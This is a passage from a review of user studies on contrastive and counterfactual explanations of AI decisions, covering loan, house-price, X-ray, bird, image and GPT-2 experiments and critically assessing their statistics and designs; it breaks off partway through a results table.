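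Winikoff then ran an online experiment with written scenarios about two simulated agents, a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 responses for failing at least one attention check and another 27 for inconsistent answers to two measures of trust. The second exclusion is a slight problem because trust was one of the outcomes. The remaining 104 people were in three groups of about 35, who saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Afterwards, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side for all six scenarios.

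| What the agent did | Contrastive explanation, in short | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed the batter by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | It was not yet at the station | Full |
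| Drone gave supplies to a rescuer | It had arrived with the supplies and not yet delivered them | No significant preference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | It did not have the supplies and was not at the depot | No significant preference |

Winikoff has a plausible account of the spatula scenario. The foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it in the air. The pancake's first side has to be done either way, so the program left that fact out. But participants may not have been thinking of tossing. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would want the fact that the program left out.

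The low-battery scenario seems to have the same problem, though Winikoff does not discuss it. Its foil was charging the battery immediately, but a reader is more likely to wonder why the drone was not guiding the rescuer it had agreed to help, and the low battery appears only in the full explanation. In four of the six scenarios, the contrastive text never stated its foil, so participants were just comparing a short list of reasons with a longer one. Some of the longer lists were repetitive. For example, the full explanation for the cupboard scenario includes both that the robot had not collected the ingredients and that it had not collected everything it needed.

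The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail, but with about 35 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.67 standard deviations or more. People who saw contrastive explanations said they understood the decision better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). Six tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. Participants also rated their own understanding, and the study did not test whether they could predict what the agents would do.

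Participants trusted the agents significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and for the drone it was 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, for which the medians were 3.33 for one agent and 3.5 for the other. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people who saw none. The results could therefore mean that long explanations reduce trust, and that contrastive ones reduce it less because they are short.

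Winikoff argues that because the agents were trustworthy, the higher trust is evidence that contrastive explanations are effective. But the experiment had no untrustworthy agent for comparison, so an explanation that raised trust in any agent, trustworthy or not, would have produced the same result.

### Six ways to explain a decision

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared more explanation styles and used a much larger sample. They analysed responses collected in 2022 from 698 people in the United States. Each person read about one automated decision and ranked six explanations of it. The decisions included a rejected loan, a medical diagnosis, a late arrival predicted by a driving app and a film recommendation.

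The "complete" style gives all the reasons a loan was rejected. The counterfactual style describes what would have led to approval. One contrastive style compares the applicant with someone who got a loan, and another compares her with herself at a time when she could get one. The last two compare her with other rejected applicants, using either a few factors or all of them.

Across all the decisions, people ranked the complete style first for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference. They found its important information harder to pick out than in most other styles, but still rated it best for understanding why the decision was made. The counterfactual ranked second to last for sufficiency and understandability.

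The loan was an exception, where people most liked the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. For the late arrival, people liked a comparison with their usual journey about as much as the complete explanation. That comparison contrasted last night's heavy snow with an ordinary trip without it, which is close to Hilton and Slugoski's idea of citing what was abnormal.

The study cannot fully separate contrast from brevity, because all three contrastive and counterfactual styles gave only a few factors while the complete style gave all of them. But length alone does not explain the rankings, because the comparison with similar rejected people that used all the factors was also long, and it came second to last for trust and usefulness. In written comments, 14 people objected to being compared with others, and 13 did not want comparisons of any kind. However, 17 liked being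 compared with people similar to themselves, so the choice of whom to compare with also matters.

### Choosing between formats

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, dealt with the problem of length by varying it separately. They used choice-based conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in several ways. A statistical model then estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers a product's appeal.

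Here the products were explanations. Participants chose between a counterfactual and a ranking of the most important features, a simple kind of feature attribution. A "one-sided" ranking listed only features that favoured the decision, while a "two-sided" ranking also included features that counted against it. One explanation in each pair used three features and the other used six. The first study had 216 participants and covered targeted advertisements and rejected loans. The second had 960 and covered approved and denied loans for a laptop or a house.

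The table gives the estimated appeal of each format in five of the six situations. A higher number means a more popular format, and each row sums to zero apart from rounding.

| Decision explained | Counterfactual | One-sided ranking | Two-sided ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertisement | −0.44 | 0.77 | −0.33 |
| Rejected loan (first study) | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Approved laptop loan | −0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
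| Approved mortgage | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Denied laptop loan | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Under the standard logit model for such data, the gap of 1.2 between the one-sided ranking and the counterfactual for advertisements means that a typical person would choose the ranking about 77% of the time, other things being equal. For an approved mortgage, they would choose the two-sided ranking over the counterfactual about 83% of the time. When the lender rejected the applicant, none of the differences between formats were significant, either in the cases shown or for mortgages.

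Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Counterfactuals are less appealing after a loan is approved, because people tend to find it easier to think about what happened than about what did not, and few people want to hear how they could have been refused. After a refusal, the counterfactual describes the outcome they wanted. The result broadly agrees with the loan rankings of Ahn and colleagues, although in the conjoint studies counterfactuals were only about as popular as the alternatives even after a refusal.

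People also preferred explanations with six features to those with three in almost every situation. This goes against the assumption that shorter explanations are more appealing, and it suggests that "complete" explanations are popular elsewhere partly because they contain more. But the conjoint studies have their own confounds. The formats differed in visual presentation, use of numbers and wording, and a counterfactual about an advertisement can involve an awkward double negative (if you had *not* visited these sites, you would *not* have seen it). Participants also chose on behalf of a fictional person, so they were partly guessing what someone else would like.

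### Preference and performance

Even a clear preference for one explanation would not show that it works best. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) measured both preference and effectiveness in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. They trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn reward. The cars earned different amounts for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched a car in four situations, then judged which of two rewards influenced its driving more.

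One explanation was a video showing what the car did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. Another was a bar chart of the car's estimate of each reward from its chosen action. A third combined the video with bars for both actions. In a first experiment, 115 people each saw either one of these types or no explanation of the individual actions. The share of correct answers was 64% with the combination, 45% with the chart, 42% with the video and 31% with no explanation.

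In a second experiment, 49 people used all three types and then ranked them. The counterfactual video was ranked first by 28 people but had the lowest score (0.40). The combination had the highest score (0.63), but 26 people ranked it last, and one participant found it too confusing. Tiredness may have affected the ranking, because Amitai and colleagues always showed the combination last. The first experiment did not have this problem, and the combination also produced the best scores there. The scores for the video and the chart did not differ significantly in either experiment, so the evidence does not show that people preferred the worse of those two.

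Satisfaction ratings were also a poor guide to how well a group scored. In the first experiment, the group that saw no explanations of individual actions scored lowest and had the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

Explanations can also improve people's understanding without satisfying them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) generated counterfactual images for game-playing agents. Participants in its user study understood the agents' strategies better with the counterfactuals than without, but were not satisfied with them. Their better understanding did not help them choose the right agent for a particular task.

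## Do these explanations help people predict what a model will do?

People sometimes predict a simple model better after reading counterfactual explanations than after reading none. But in experiments with rule-based systems and tabular data (records with a fixed set of features, such as loan applications), contrastive and counterfactual explanations have not reliably helped people more than other kinds. In a recent experiment with 236 people, none of the explanations significantly improved their predictions.

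### "Why" and "why not"

*Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) describes an early experiment on systems that sense something about a person's situation and act on it. More than 200 people looked at examples of a system's behaviour and then took a test of how well they understood it. Some read why the system had acted as it did, while others read a contrastive explanation of why it had not done something else. The people given contrastive explanations performed adequately but understood the system less well than the other group.

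Lim and colleagues also tested "how to" and "what if" explanations. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) review earlier work and report that all four kinds improved people's ability to predict and diagnose the system's behaviour compared with no explanation. They class the "what if" kind as counterfactual and report that it was not appreciably better than the others.

In an experiment by Lage and colleagues (2019), which the same review covers, people given a simple set of the system's rules predicted its outputs quickly and accurately. They were slower and less accurate when they used the same rules to judge whether a change to the input would change the output. Counterfactual simulation therefore seems harder than predicting outputs, even for people who know the rules.

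### A blood-alcohol app

Warren and colleagues ran their own experiment with SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. In a training phase, 127 participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. A control group of 43 saw only the answer, for example that John was over the limit. Another 43 saw a causal explanation, that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The remaining 41 saw a counterfactual, that he would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without answers or explanations.

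Across both phases, people who saw counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers chose cases where changing one feature could change the model's decision. Many of these cases were probably borderline, which may be why all three groups scored so low.

The advantage of counterfactuals over no explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.003) but amounted to about 2 more correct answers in every 40. The paper gives the effect size as d = 0.22, but its reported means and standard deviations imply about 0.57. The advantage did not differ significantly between the two phases. Participants answered each training case before they saw its explanation, so any benefit during training must have come from explanations of earlier cases. People seem to have learned something they could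 apply to new cases.

The counterfactual group may have learned more from extra examples than from contrast. The counterfactual about John includes a second example, a person just like him who drank 3 units and was under the limit. Over 40 training cases, the counterfactual group effectively saw the app's answers for 80 people, while the control group saw them for 40. The causal explanation pointed to an important feature, but participants could already see its value on the screen. The experiment would have needed another group, shown all 80 cases without explanations, to separate the effect of contrast from that of extra examples.

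The causal group did not differ significantly from the control or counterfactual group. With about 42 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest advantage of counterfactual over causal explanations. Warren and colleagues report a significant upward trend from control to causal to counterfactual, but the trend test appears to use the test cases as its sample rather than the people.

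Counterfactuals got much higher satisfaction and trust ratings than causal explanations (d = 0.76 and 0.88), but neither rating was significantly higher than in the control group. People may have disliked the causal sentences, which told them almost nothing new, rather than especially liked the counterfactuals.

In the same experiment, people improved from training to test on cases about gender (d = 0.50) and stomach fullness (d = 0.39), but not on cases about units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suggest that how many values a feature can take matters more than whether it is categorical or continuous. Gender and stomach fullness had two values each in these cases, whereas weight had 36 and drinking time had 60.

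The effect of explanations did not vary significantly between features (p = 0.335), and the improvement with practice did not depend on which explanation people saw. Counterfactuals might have been expected to help most with two-valued features, because saying that the app would have given a different answer for a woman covers the only other value, while a counterfactual about weight covers one value out of dozens. The results show that two-valued features are easier to learn, but not that counterfactuals make them easier.

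### Counterfactuals and LIME

The causal explanations in the SafeLimit experiment were a weak baseline, because each one named a single feature without showing how much it mattered. Hase and Bansal compared a counterfactual method with LIME, the feature attribution method, in the simulation tests described earlier. Their tabular task used a neural network that predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

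LIME explanations listed five features with their weights, a baseline and the predicted output. The counterfactual method, called Decision Boundary, searched for an altered record that received the other prediction with as few changes as possible. It then showed the changes one at a time, with the model's score after each. This is more informative than an ordinary counterfactual because people could see how much each change moved the score, as well as the end result.

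Without explanations, people predicted the network's output correctly about 71% of the time. The table shows how much each method changed their accuracy on the forward and counterfactual tests combined.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (p = 0.014) | 2.4 to 20.1 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 (p = 0.271) | −4.8 to 15.4 |

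Only LIME produced a significant improvement, but this does not show that LIME is better than the counterfactual method. The two differ by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if we treat the estimates as independent. The counterfactual result is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a larger benefit than LIME's.

The sample was also very small. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students, some of whom took part twice, and divided them among ten combinations of method and data type. They aimed for at least three complete tests per combination before assigning the remaining participants to a method that combined several explanations. With so few tests, one unusually good or bad participant could change a result a lot. Even if none of the methods has any effect, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one of ten comparisons will be significant at the 5% level. The result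 for LIME is encouraging, but it needs to be replicated with more participants.

In Hase and Bansal's study, counterfactual explanations called Decision Boundary explanations did not significantly change accuracy on forward simulation (−0.9 points) or counterfactual simulation (+2.5 points). Counterfactual simulation asks people to predict the effect of a change, so these explanations might be expected to help most there. The only method that significantly improved counterfactual simulation (by 9.5 points, p = 0.032) explained each prediction by showing a similar example from the training data. Hase and Bansal report results for each test only with tabular and text data combined.

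This is not very surprising, because an explanation describes the change that the algorithm found, while the test question is about a different one. Someone who knows that more education would have changed the prediction still has to work out how longer working hours would affect it.

### Predicting how confident a model is

Counterfactuals had larger effects in two experiments from *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023). Participants predicted the model's confidence rather than its output. Confidence meant the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely outputs. The counterfactuals changed the model's confidence but not its output. For example, the model was 57.8% confident that a 63-year-old service worker earned less than $50,000. If he had been a manager, it would still have predicted an income below $50,000, but with only 30.1%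 confidence.

One experiment used predictions about income and the other used predictions about whether employees would leave their jobs. Each had 90 participants, split evenly between three groups. One group saw counterfactual examples in a table, another saw a graph of how the model's confidence varied as one feature changed and everything else stayed the same, and the third saw no explanations. In each of ten questions, participants saw three people and chose whose prediction the model was most confident about. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost two for a wrong one, and scored zero if they said they did not have enough information.

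In both experiments, the two groups with explanations scored significantly higher than the group without them (p < 0.005, r > 0.41). An r of 0.41 is roughly equivalent to a d of 0.9, a large effect. But the comparison favored the groups with explanations. One question showed three people who differed only in their job: service worker, manager or skilled specialist. The explanation gave the model's confidence for a different person in each of those jobs, so participants could find the highest number and choose that job. The control group saw only the three people and the predicted output, which was the same for all three, so they knew nothing about the model's confidence. A random guess would lose a point on average, so their best strategy was often to say that they did not have enough information.

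People who saw explanations had to assume that what an explanation showed about one person would hold for another. This was safe in these experiments because the model was a logistic regression, in which each feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction. It would be riskier with a more complicated model. No group saw feature attributions, so we don't know whether a list of weights would have worked as well.

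Le and colleagues also asked participants to explain their answers, and the comments show why a single example is not always enough. One question listed three employees with daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247. The model was more confident that an employee would leave when the rate was lower, so 200 was correct. One participant missed this trend and chose 247 because it was closest to 400, the rate with the highest confidence in the explanation. Others declined to answer because the explanation was about a sales representative and the question was about lab technicians.

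The graphs showed more of the model's behaviour, but people were often unwilling to extend a line beyond its end. For continuous features, people who saw graphs answered "not enough information" 27 times, and gave this as the reason 15 of those times. Scores did not differ significantly between the two formats, though with 30 people per group the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

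### One point or a range

A single counterfactual contains little information about a model. In the lending example, the applicant learns from a *point counterfactual* that she would have had the loan with a debt ratio of 30. This shows only that the model approves her income of 50 with that debt ratio. To predict the decision for a debt ratio of 25, she has to assume that less debt never counts against an applicant. That assumption is sensible for lending, but the explanation doesn't include it.

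An *interval counterfactual* gives a range for each feature, such that every combination within the ranges produces the desired output. The lender could tell her that it approves anyone with an income between 50 and 60 and a debt ratio between 20 and 30. The worst combination, an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 30, still passes with a score of 0, so all the others pass too. She now knows the decision for a debt ratio of 25, and for someone with an income of 55 and a debt ratio of 28.

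The ranges also leave out many successful applications. An applicant with an income of 57.5 and a debt ratio of 35 is outside the ranges but would also score 0 and get the loan. Someone who thought the ranges covered every successful application would predict a refusal. The ranges also don't show how much extra income makes up for more debt, so a person could not use them to predict every decision.

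In the loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, explanations that gave ranges led to better understanding than explanations that gave single values. But the experiment had no group without explanations, so it could not show whether single values helped.

### House prices with four kinds of help

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared point and interval counterfactuals with feature attributions and with no explanation. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate house prices from ten features such as living area, garden size and year of construction. The data were synthetic but based on the Dutch housing market. The model was fairly accurate, accounting for about 77% of the price variation in new data.

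The 236 participants came from an online work platform. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- **No explanation.** People saw only the AI's predictions.
- **Feature importance.** People also saw SHAP scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction.
- **Point counterfactual.** People saw a set of changes to the house that would have lowered the AI's prediction by 50,000.
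- **Interval counterfactual.** People saw ranges of feature values that would have lowered it by that much. Each range covered 10% of the feature's full range.

Each person saw only one kind of explanation, although the abstract describes the design as "within-subjects", which would mean that everyone saw every kind. Within each group, some people saw the information as sentences, some as a table and some as a picture.

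**Estimating the true price.** In the first block, participants saw 20 houses with the AI's predicted price and, except in the control group, an explanation. They estimated the true price of each house and then learned what it was. The table shows how much smaller each group's errors were than the control group's, after adjusting for gender, education and age. The researchers transformed the errors to make their distribution closer to normal, and the differences are in standard deviations of the transformed errors.

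| Explanation | Reduction in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactual | 0.164 | below 0.05 |
| Point counterfactual | 0.123 | 0.079 |
| Feature importance | 0.097 | 0.163 |

Only interval counterfactuals did significantly better than no explanation on this measure. In their discussion, Röber and colleagues report no statistically significant differences between the explanation types, although their abstract says the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types". The discussion is right, because the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each comparison with the control group, and a comparison between two explanation groups should have a similar one. The gap between interval and point counterfactuals is only 0.041, so it could easily be due to chance.

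Röber and colleagues treat this first measure as evidence of how well people understood the model, but it measures how accurately people estimated the true price while they could see the AI's prediction. Someone could do well by copying that prediction without knowing anything about the model, or by understanding the model well enough to depart from its prediction where it was wrong. Lower error could therefore mean that people understood the model better, knew more about houses, or stayed closer to the AI's figure. Measuring how far people's estimates were from the AI's predictions would help distinguish these possibilities, but the analysis of this block uses only the distance from the true price.

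**Predicting the AI.** The second block is a much better test of understanding. Participants saw another 20 houses without the AI's prediction or an explanation, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. After each answer, they saw the true price, the AI's prediction and, except in the control group, an explanation of that prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. People who saw interval counterfactuals did not predict the AI significantly better than people who saw no explanations, despite having seen 20 explanations before the block and another after each answer.

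The explanations may still have helped people predict the model's decisions. If the groups were equal in size, each had 59 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations in people's average scores with 80% power. A smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. The task was also hard, because a random forest with ten features has no simple formula to discover. Participants earned £1.50 for a session that took about 25 minutes on average, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that some may have answered carelessly. Careless answers add noise that makes real differences harder to detect.

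The counterfactuals may also have been poorly suited to the test. They showed only changes that would lower the AI's prediction by 50,000, and each described changes to a single house. To predict the price of a new house, participants needed to know roughly what the AI predicted for a typical house and how much each feature raised or lowered that prediction.

**Choosing between oneself and the AI.** In the last block, participants saw 30 houses and chose whether they or the AI should estimate each price. They did not see the AI's prediction before choosing. Large errors reduced their chance of winning a £50 gift card. In half of the trials, three of the ten features were hidden.

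When all the features were visible, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group did (p < 0.01). The other two groups did not differ significantly from the control group. When some features were hidden, all four groups chose the AI more than half the time, and explanations made no significant difference.

The regression coefficient of 3.989 means that seeing interval counterfactuals would multiply a given person's odds of choosing the AI by about 54. The estimate is probably this large because the statistical model gives each person a separate baseline. If many participants chose the AI almost always or almost never, the baselines would vary widely, and it would take a huge change in odds to produce a moderate change in the group average.

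Röber and colleagues interpret this result as greater trust. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was usually a good decision in this experiment. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not test whether people who saw interval counterfactuals would also have chosen an inaccurate AI more often.

The interval group's smaller errors in the first block may have come from following the AI's price more closely, since the group was more willing to use the AI but no better at predicting it. The experiment did not test this directly. If it is true, the interval counterfactuals led people to use the model more without noticeably improving their knowledge of how it works.

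### Results on predicting the model

The table lists only the results about predicting or understanding the model, so it leaves out the first and last blocks of the house-price experiment.

| Study | Participants | Explanations compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | More than 200 | "Why", "why not", "how to", "what if", none | "Why not" led to less understanding than "why" |
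| Hase and Bansal, tabular data | 32 in total, shared with the text task | LIME, Decision Boundary and three others, each against unexplained examples | LIME +11.3 points; Decision Boundary +5.3 points, not significant |
| Warren and colleagues | 127 | Counterfactual, causal, none | 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% correct; only counterfactual against none was significant |
| Le and colleagues | 90 in each of two experiments | Counterfactual examples, counterfactual graphs, none | Both formats beat none (r > 0.41); no significant difference between them |
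| Röber and colleagues, second block | 236 | Interval counterfactual, point counterfactual, feature importance, none | No significant differences |

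## Do the results carry over to images and text?

The results carry over only partly. The largest benefit was in a study of chest X-rays, where people who saw counterfactual images predicted a classifier's decisions much better than people who saw heat maps. But the heat maps were a weak comparison, and in another study counterfactual images worked about as well as a simple grid of examples. For text, the most direct test found a very small advantage for contrastive explanations. That test used a language model from 2019, and similar tests on newer models are hard to find.

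### What changes when the features are pixels or words

Lowering an applicant's debt ratio from 40 to 30 describes another possible applicant, but changing a few hundred pixels in a photograph rarely produces another realistic photograph. Goyal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) that optimising the pixels directly is unlikely to give a result that people can interpret. Researchers therefore need a way to produce a realistic altered image, such as copying parts of a real one or training a second network to generate it. What people learn then depends partly on how well that method works. Text has a similar problem, since deleting or replacing one word can leave a sentence that nobody would write.

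Image and text models also have many more foils. The lender could approve an application or refer it, but a classifier for 200 bird species has 199 alternatives to any output, and a language model generates each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much the choice of foil matters in explanations of bird photographs. They explained the same photograph several times and checked how often their method picked out the same part as most important. The explanations agreed 78% of the time when they kept the foil species and changed only the picture representing it, compared with 42% when they changed the species. This supports Lipton's point that the relevant cause depends on the foil, so an explanation with the wrong foil will often direct people to the wrong part of the image.

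### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues build their explanations from two photographs, one of the bird to be explained and one of the foil species. The classifier divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and computes a set of features for each cell. The method tries all 2,401 ways of replacing one cell's features in the first photograph with those of a cell in the second, and keeps the swap that most increases the probability of the foil. It repeats this until the classifier's output changes.

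Changing the model's output to the foil took 5.3 swaps on average when the foil was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. The bird examples in the paper show only the first swap. Replacing a highlighted beak would therefore make the foil more likely, but often would not change the output by itself.

The researchers tested whether these explanations could teach people to recognise birds. In each session, a participant learned to distinguish two species from nine training images and then classified five test images without help. After a wrong answer in training, some participants learned only that they were wrong. A second group also saw the region that mattered most according to Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method for images, and a third saw a counterfactual explanation. The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, who completed about six sessions each.

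| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct on the test |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 78.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.3% |
| "Wrong" only | 71.1% |

Grad-CAM was a reasonable baseline, but the experiment was too small to support a conclusion. Goyal and colleagues report that counterfactuals beat plain feedback with 87% confidence and Grad-CAM with 51% confidence, or p-values of about 0.13 and 0.49. They say the comparison with feature attribution needs further study. In a smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without, but there was no Grad-CAM group.

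The counterfactuals also used a second photograph, of a bird from the other species in a similar pose. People may have learned from the extra example rather than from the highlighted difference, as in the SafeLimit experiment. The test also measured whether they had learned the species, not whether they could predict the classifier's decisions.

*SCOUT* (2020) repeated the bird-teaching exercise with some changes. Learners could not tell the two species apart by colour alone, as they could in the original experiment, and they could not use cues outside the highlighted regions. The results suggest that counterfactual explanations can help non-experts learn such categories.

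### X-rays and heat maps

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, tested whether people could predict the model's decisions. Their classifier decided whether a chest X-ray showed pneumonia, which appears as cloudy areas in the lungs. To produce counterfactuals, they trained one network to turn healthy X-rays into ones with pneumonia and another to do the reverse. They trained two further networks to tell generated X-rays from real ones, so that the first two would learn to produce realistic images.

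This is not enough to explain a classifier, because the generators learn what separates sick lungs from healthy ones in the training data, and the classifier may rely on something else. Mertes and colleagues therefore also penalized the generators whenever an altered image failed to change the classifier's output and so was not a counterfactual. The penalty raised the share of altered images that changed the output from 37.8% to 94.7%.

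In the user study, 118 people each predicted the classifier's output on 12 X-rays. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier was wrong on half of them. Participants could move a slider that gradually turned the X-ray into its counterfactual or added a heat map from LIME or LRP, another attribution method. They learned the classifier's output after each prediction.

The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's output far more accurately than the LRP group (d = 1.47) and the LIME group (d = 1.55). But participants could see the explanation while they made each prediction, so someone who moved the slider and saw clear lungs turn cloudy could infer that the original had been classified as healthy. The heat maps gave no such hint, because they showed which areas supported the classifier's output, and cloudiness and its absence appear in the same parts of the lungs.

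Participants' descriptions of how the classifier worked are better evidence of understanding. After making their predictions, participants wrote down what they thought the classifier based its decisions on, and the researchers scored whether the answers mentioned cloudiness or clarity. The counterfactual group again did better than the LRP group (d = 0.85) and the LIME group (d = 0.66). People who saw heat maps often named a body part instead, such as the spine or abdomen.

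The study therefore supports the claim that counterfactual images work better than these heat maps when the classifier relies on texture. It cannot show that they work better than no explanation, or than a few X-rays labelled with the classifier's outputs, because it tested neither condition. Mertes and colleagues doubt that the result would extend to classifiers that rely on where objects are. Their method would also be hard to use with many classes because it needs a separate model for every pair of classes, which would mean 19,900 models for 200 bird species.

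A follow-up by the same group, *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024), did include people who saw no explanation. It tested explanations of a classifier that distinguished ankle boots from sneakers. Besides counterfactuals, it tested "alterfactuals", which change the irrelevant features as much as possible without changing the output. For example, an alterfactual might give a boot a very different colour, and the classifier would still call it a boot.

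People who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, predicted the classifier significantly better than the other groups. Counterfactuals alone had no such advantage. The groups did not differ in how well they understood which features mattered. Counterfactuals alone may not have helped because most people already know how a boot differs from a sneaker, so seeing the shaft added or removed tells them little, whereas few people know what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

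### A grid of examples as the baseline

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) has the strongest baseline. They asked whether explanations help people identify the features a classifier uses better than simply looking at its outputs does. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape were also related to the species, so the classifier learned to use them. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the species.

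The classifier was an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal features to an image. It converts an image x into features z and computes the score

f = w · z + b

whose sign determines the species. Adding αw to the features changes the score by exactly α(w · w). Running the network backwards from z + αw then gives the matching image. No separate generator is needed, so the mismatch that Mertes and colleagues had to correct cannot arise in the same way.

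Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to three groups. The first group saw rows of counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed from one species to the other. The second saw "concepts", which are patterns an algorithm had found in the network's internal activations, illustrated with highlighted images. The baseline group saw 50 ordinary images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Everyone then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

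| Feature | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Example grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid overall (p = 0.441), and the concepts did worse than guessing. The counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but made them more likely to think the background mattered. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, though the researchers had not planned the comparisons for individual features.

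The mistakes about the background came from a flaw in the counterfactuals. When Sixt and colleagues measured how much each feature changed along a row, the background changed by only 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for the legs. But 21 people noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A counterfactual about a loan can list the one number that changed, but people looking at an image have to work out which changes matter.

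Whether "irrelevant" was the right answer is also debatable. Changing only the background flipped the classifier's output in 2.6% of cases, not much less than the 3.9% for block shape, so someone who called the background relevant was not entirely wrong about the network. Unlike block shape, though, the background did not affect the output in a consistent direction, so a redder background did not reliably favour either animal.

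This baseline was strong enough to show that image counterfactuals are not automatically better than examples. Both groups saw the same number of images, and the grid showed how certain the classifier was. But the study does not show that the two are equally good, because it could reliably detect only an overall difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The researchers excluded 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 9 of the 80 in the baseline group because of their written answers. If the excluded people were the most confused, this would have made the counterfactuals look somewhat better than they were.

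### Why one word rather than another

A language model scores every word in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text. A feature attribution explains one of these scores by measuring how much each earlier word contributed to it. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) instead explains the difference between the predicted word's score and a foil's.

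One of their methods erases each earlier word in turn and measures how the scores change. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and gives these scores:

| Input | Score for "are" | Score for "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| "keys" erased | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| "cabinet" erased | 2.0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary attribution measures only the score for "are", which falls by 1.0 without "keys" and by 3.0 without "cabinet". "Cabinet" therefore seems more important, although it supports both verbs because it completes a phrase that needs a verb after it. The contrastive attribution subtracts the fall in the score for the foil, "is", from the fall in the score for "are", giving 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 for "keys" and 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 for "cabinet". The plural "keys" explains why the model chose "are" rather than "is", and the singular "cabinet" slightly favoured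 "is".

Yin and Neubig also have a faster version that estimates these effects from gradients instead of rerunning the model for each erased word. Neither version produces an altered sentence, so these explanations are not counterfactual.

They tested both versions on ten graduate students in machine learning, using GPT-2. In each trial, a student saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and predicted which one the model considered more likely. The words were easy to confuse, and the model preferred the correct one only half the time. The student was given either no explanation, an ordinary attribution or a contrastive one. The students made 4,000 predictions in total, about 800 for each row of the table, which shows percentages.

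| Explanation | Correct predictions | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | |
| Gradient, ordinary | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
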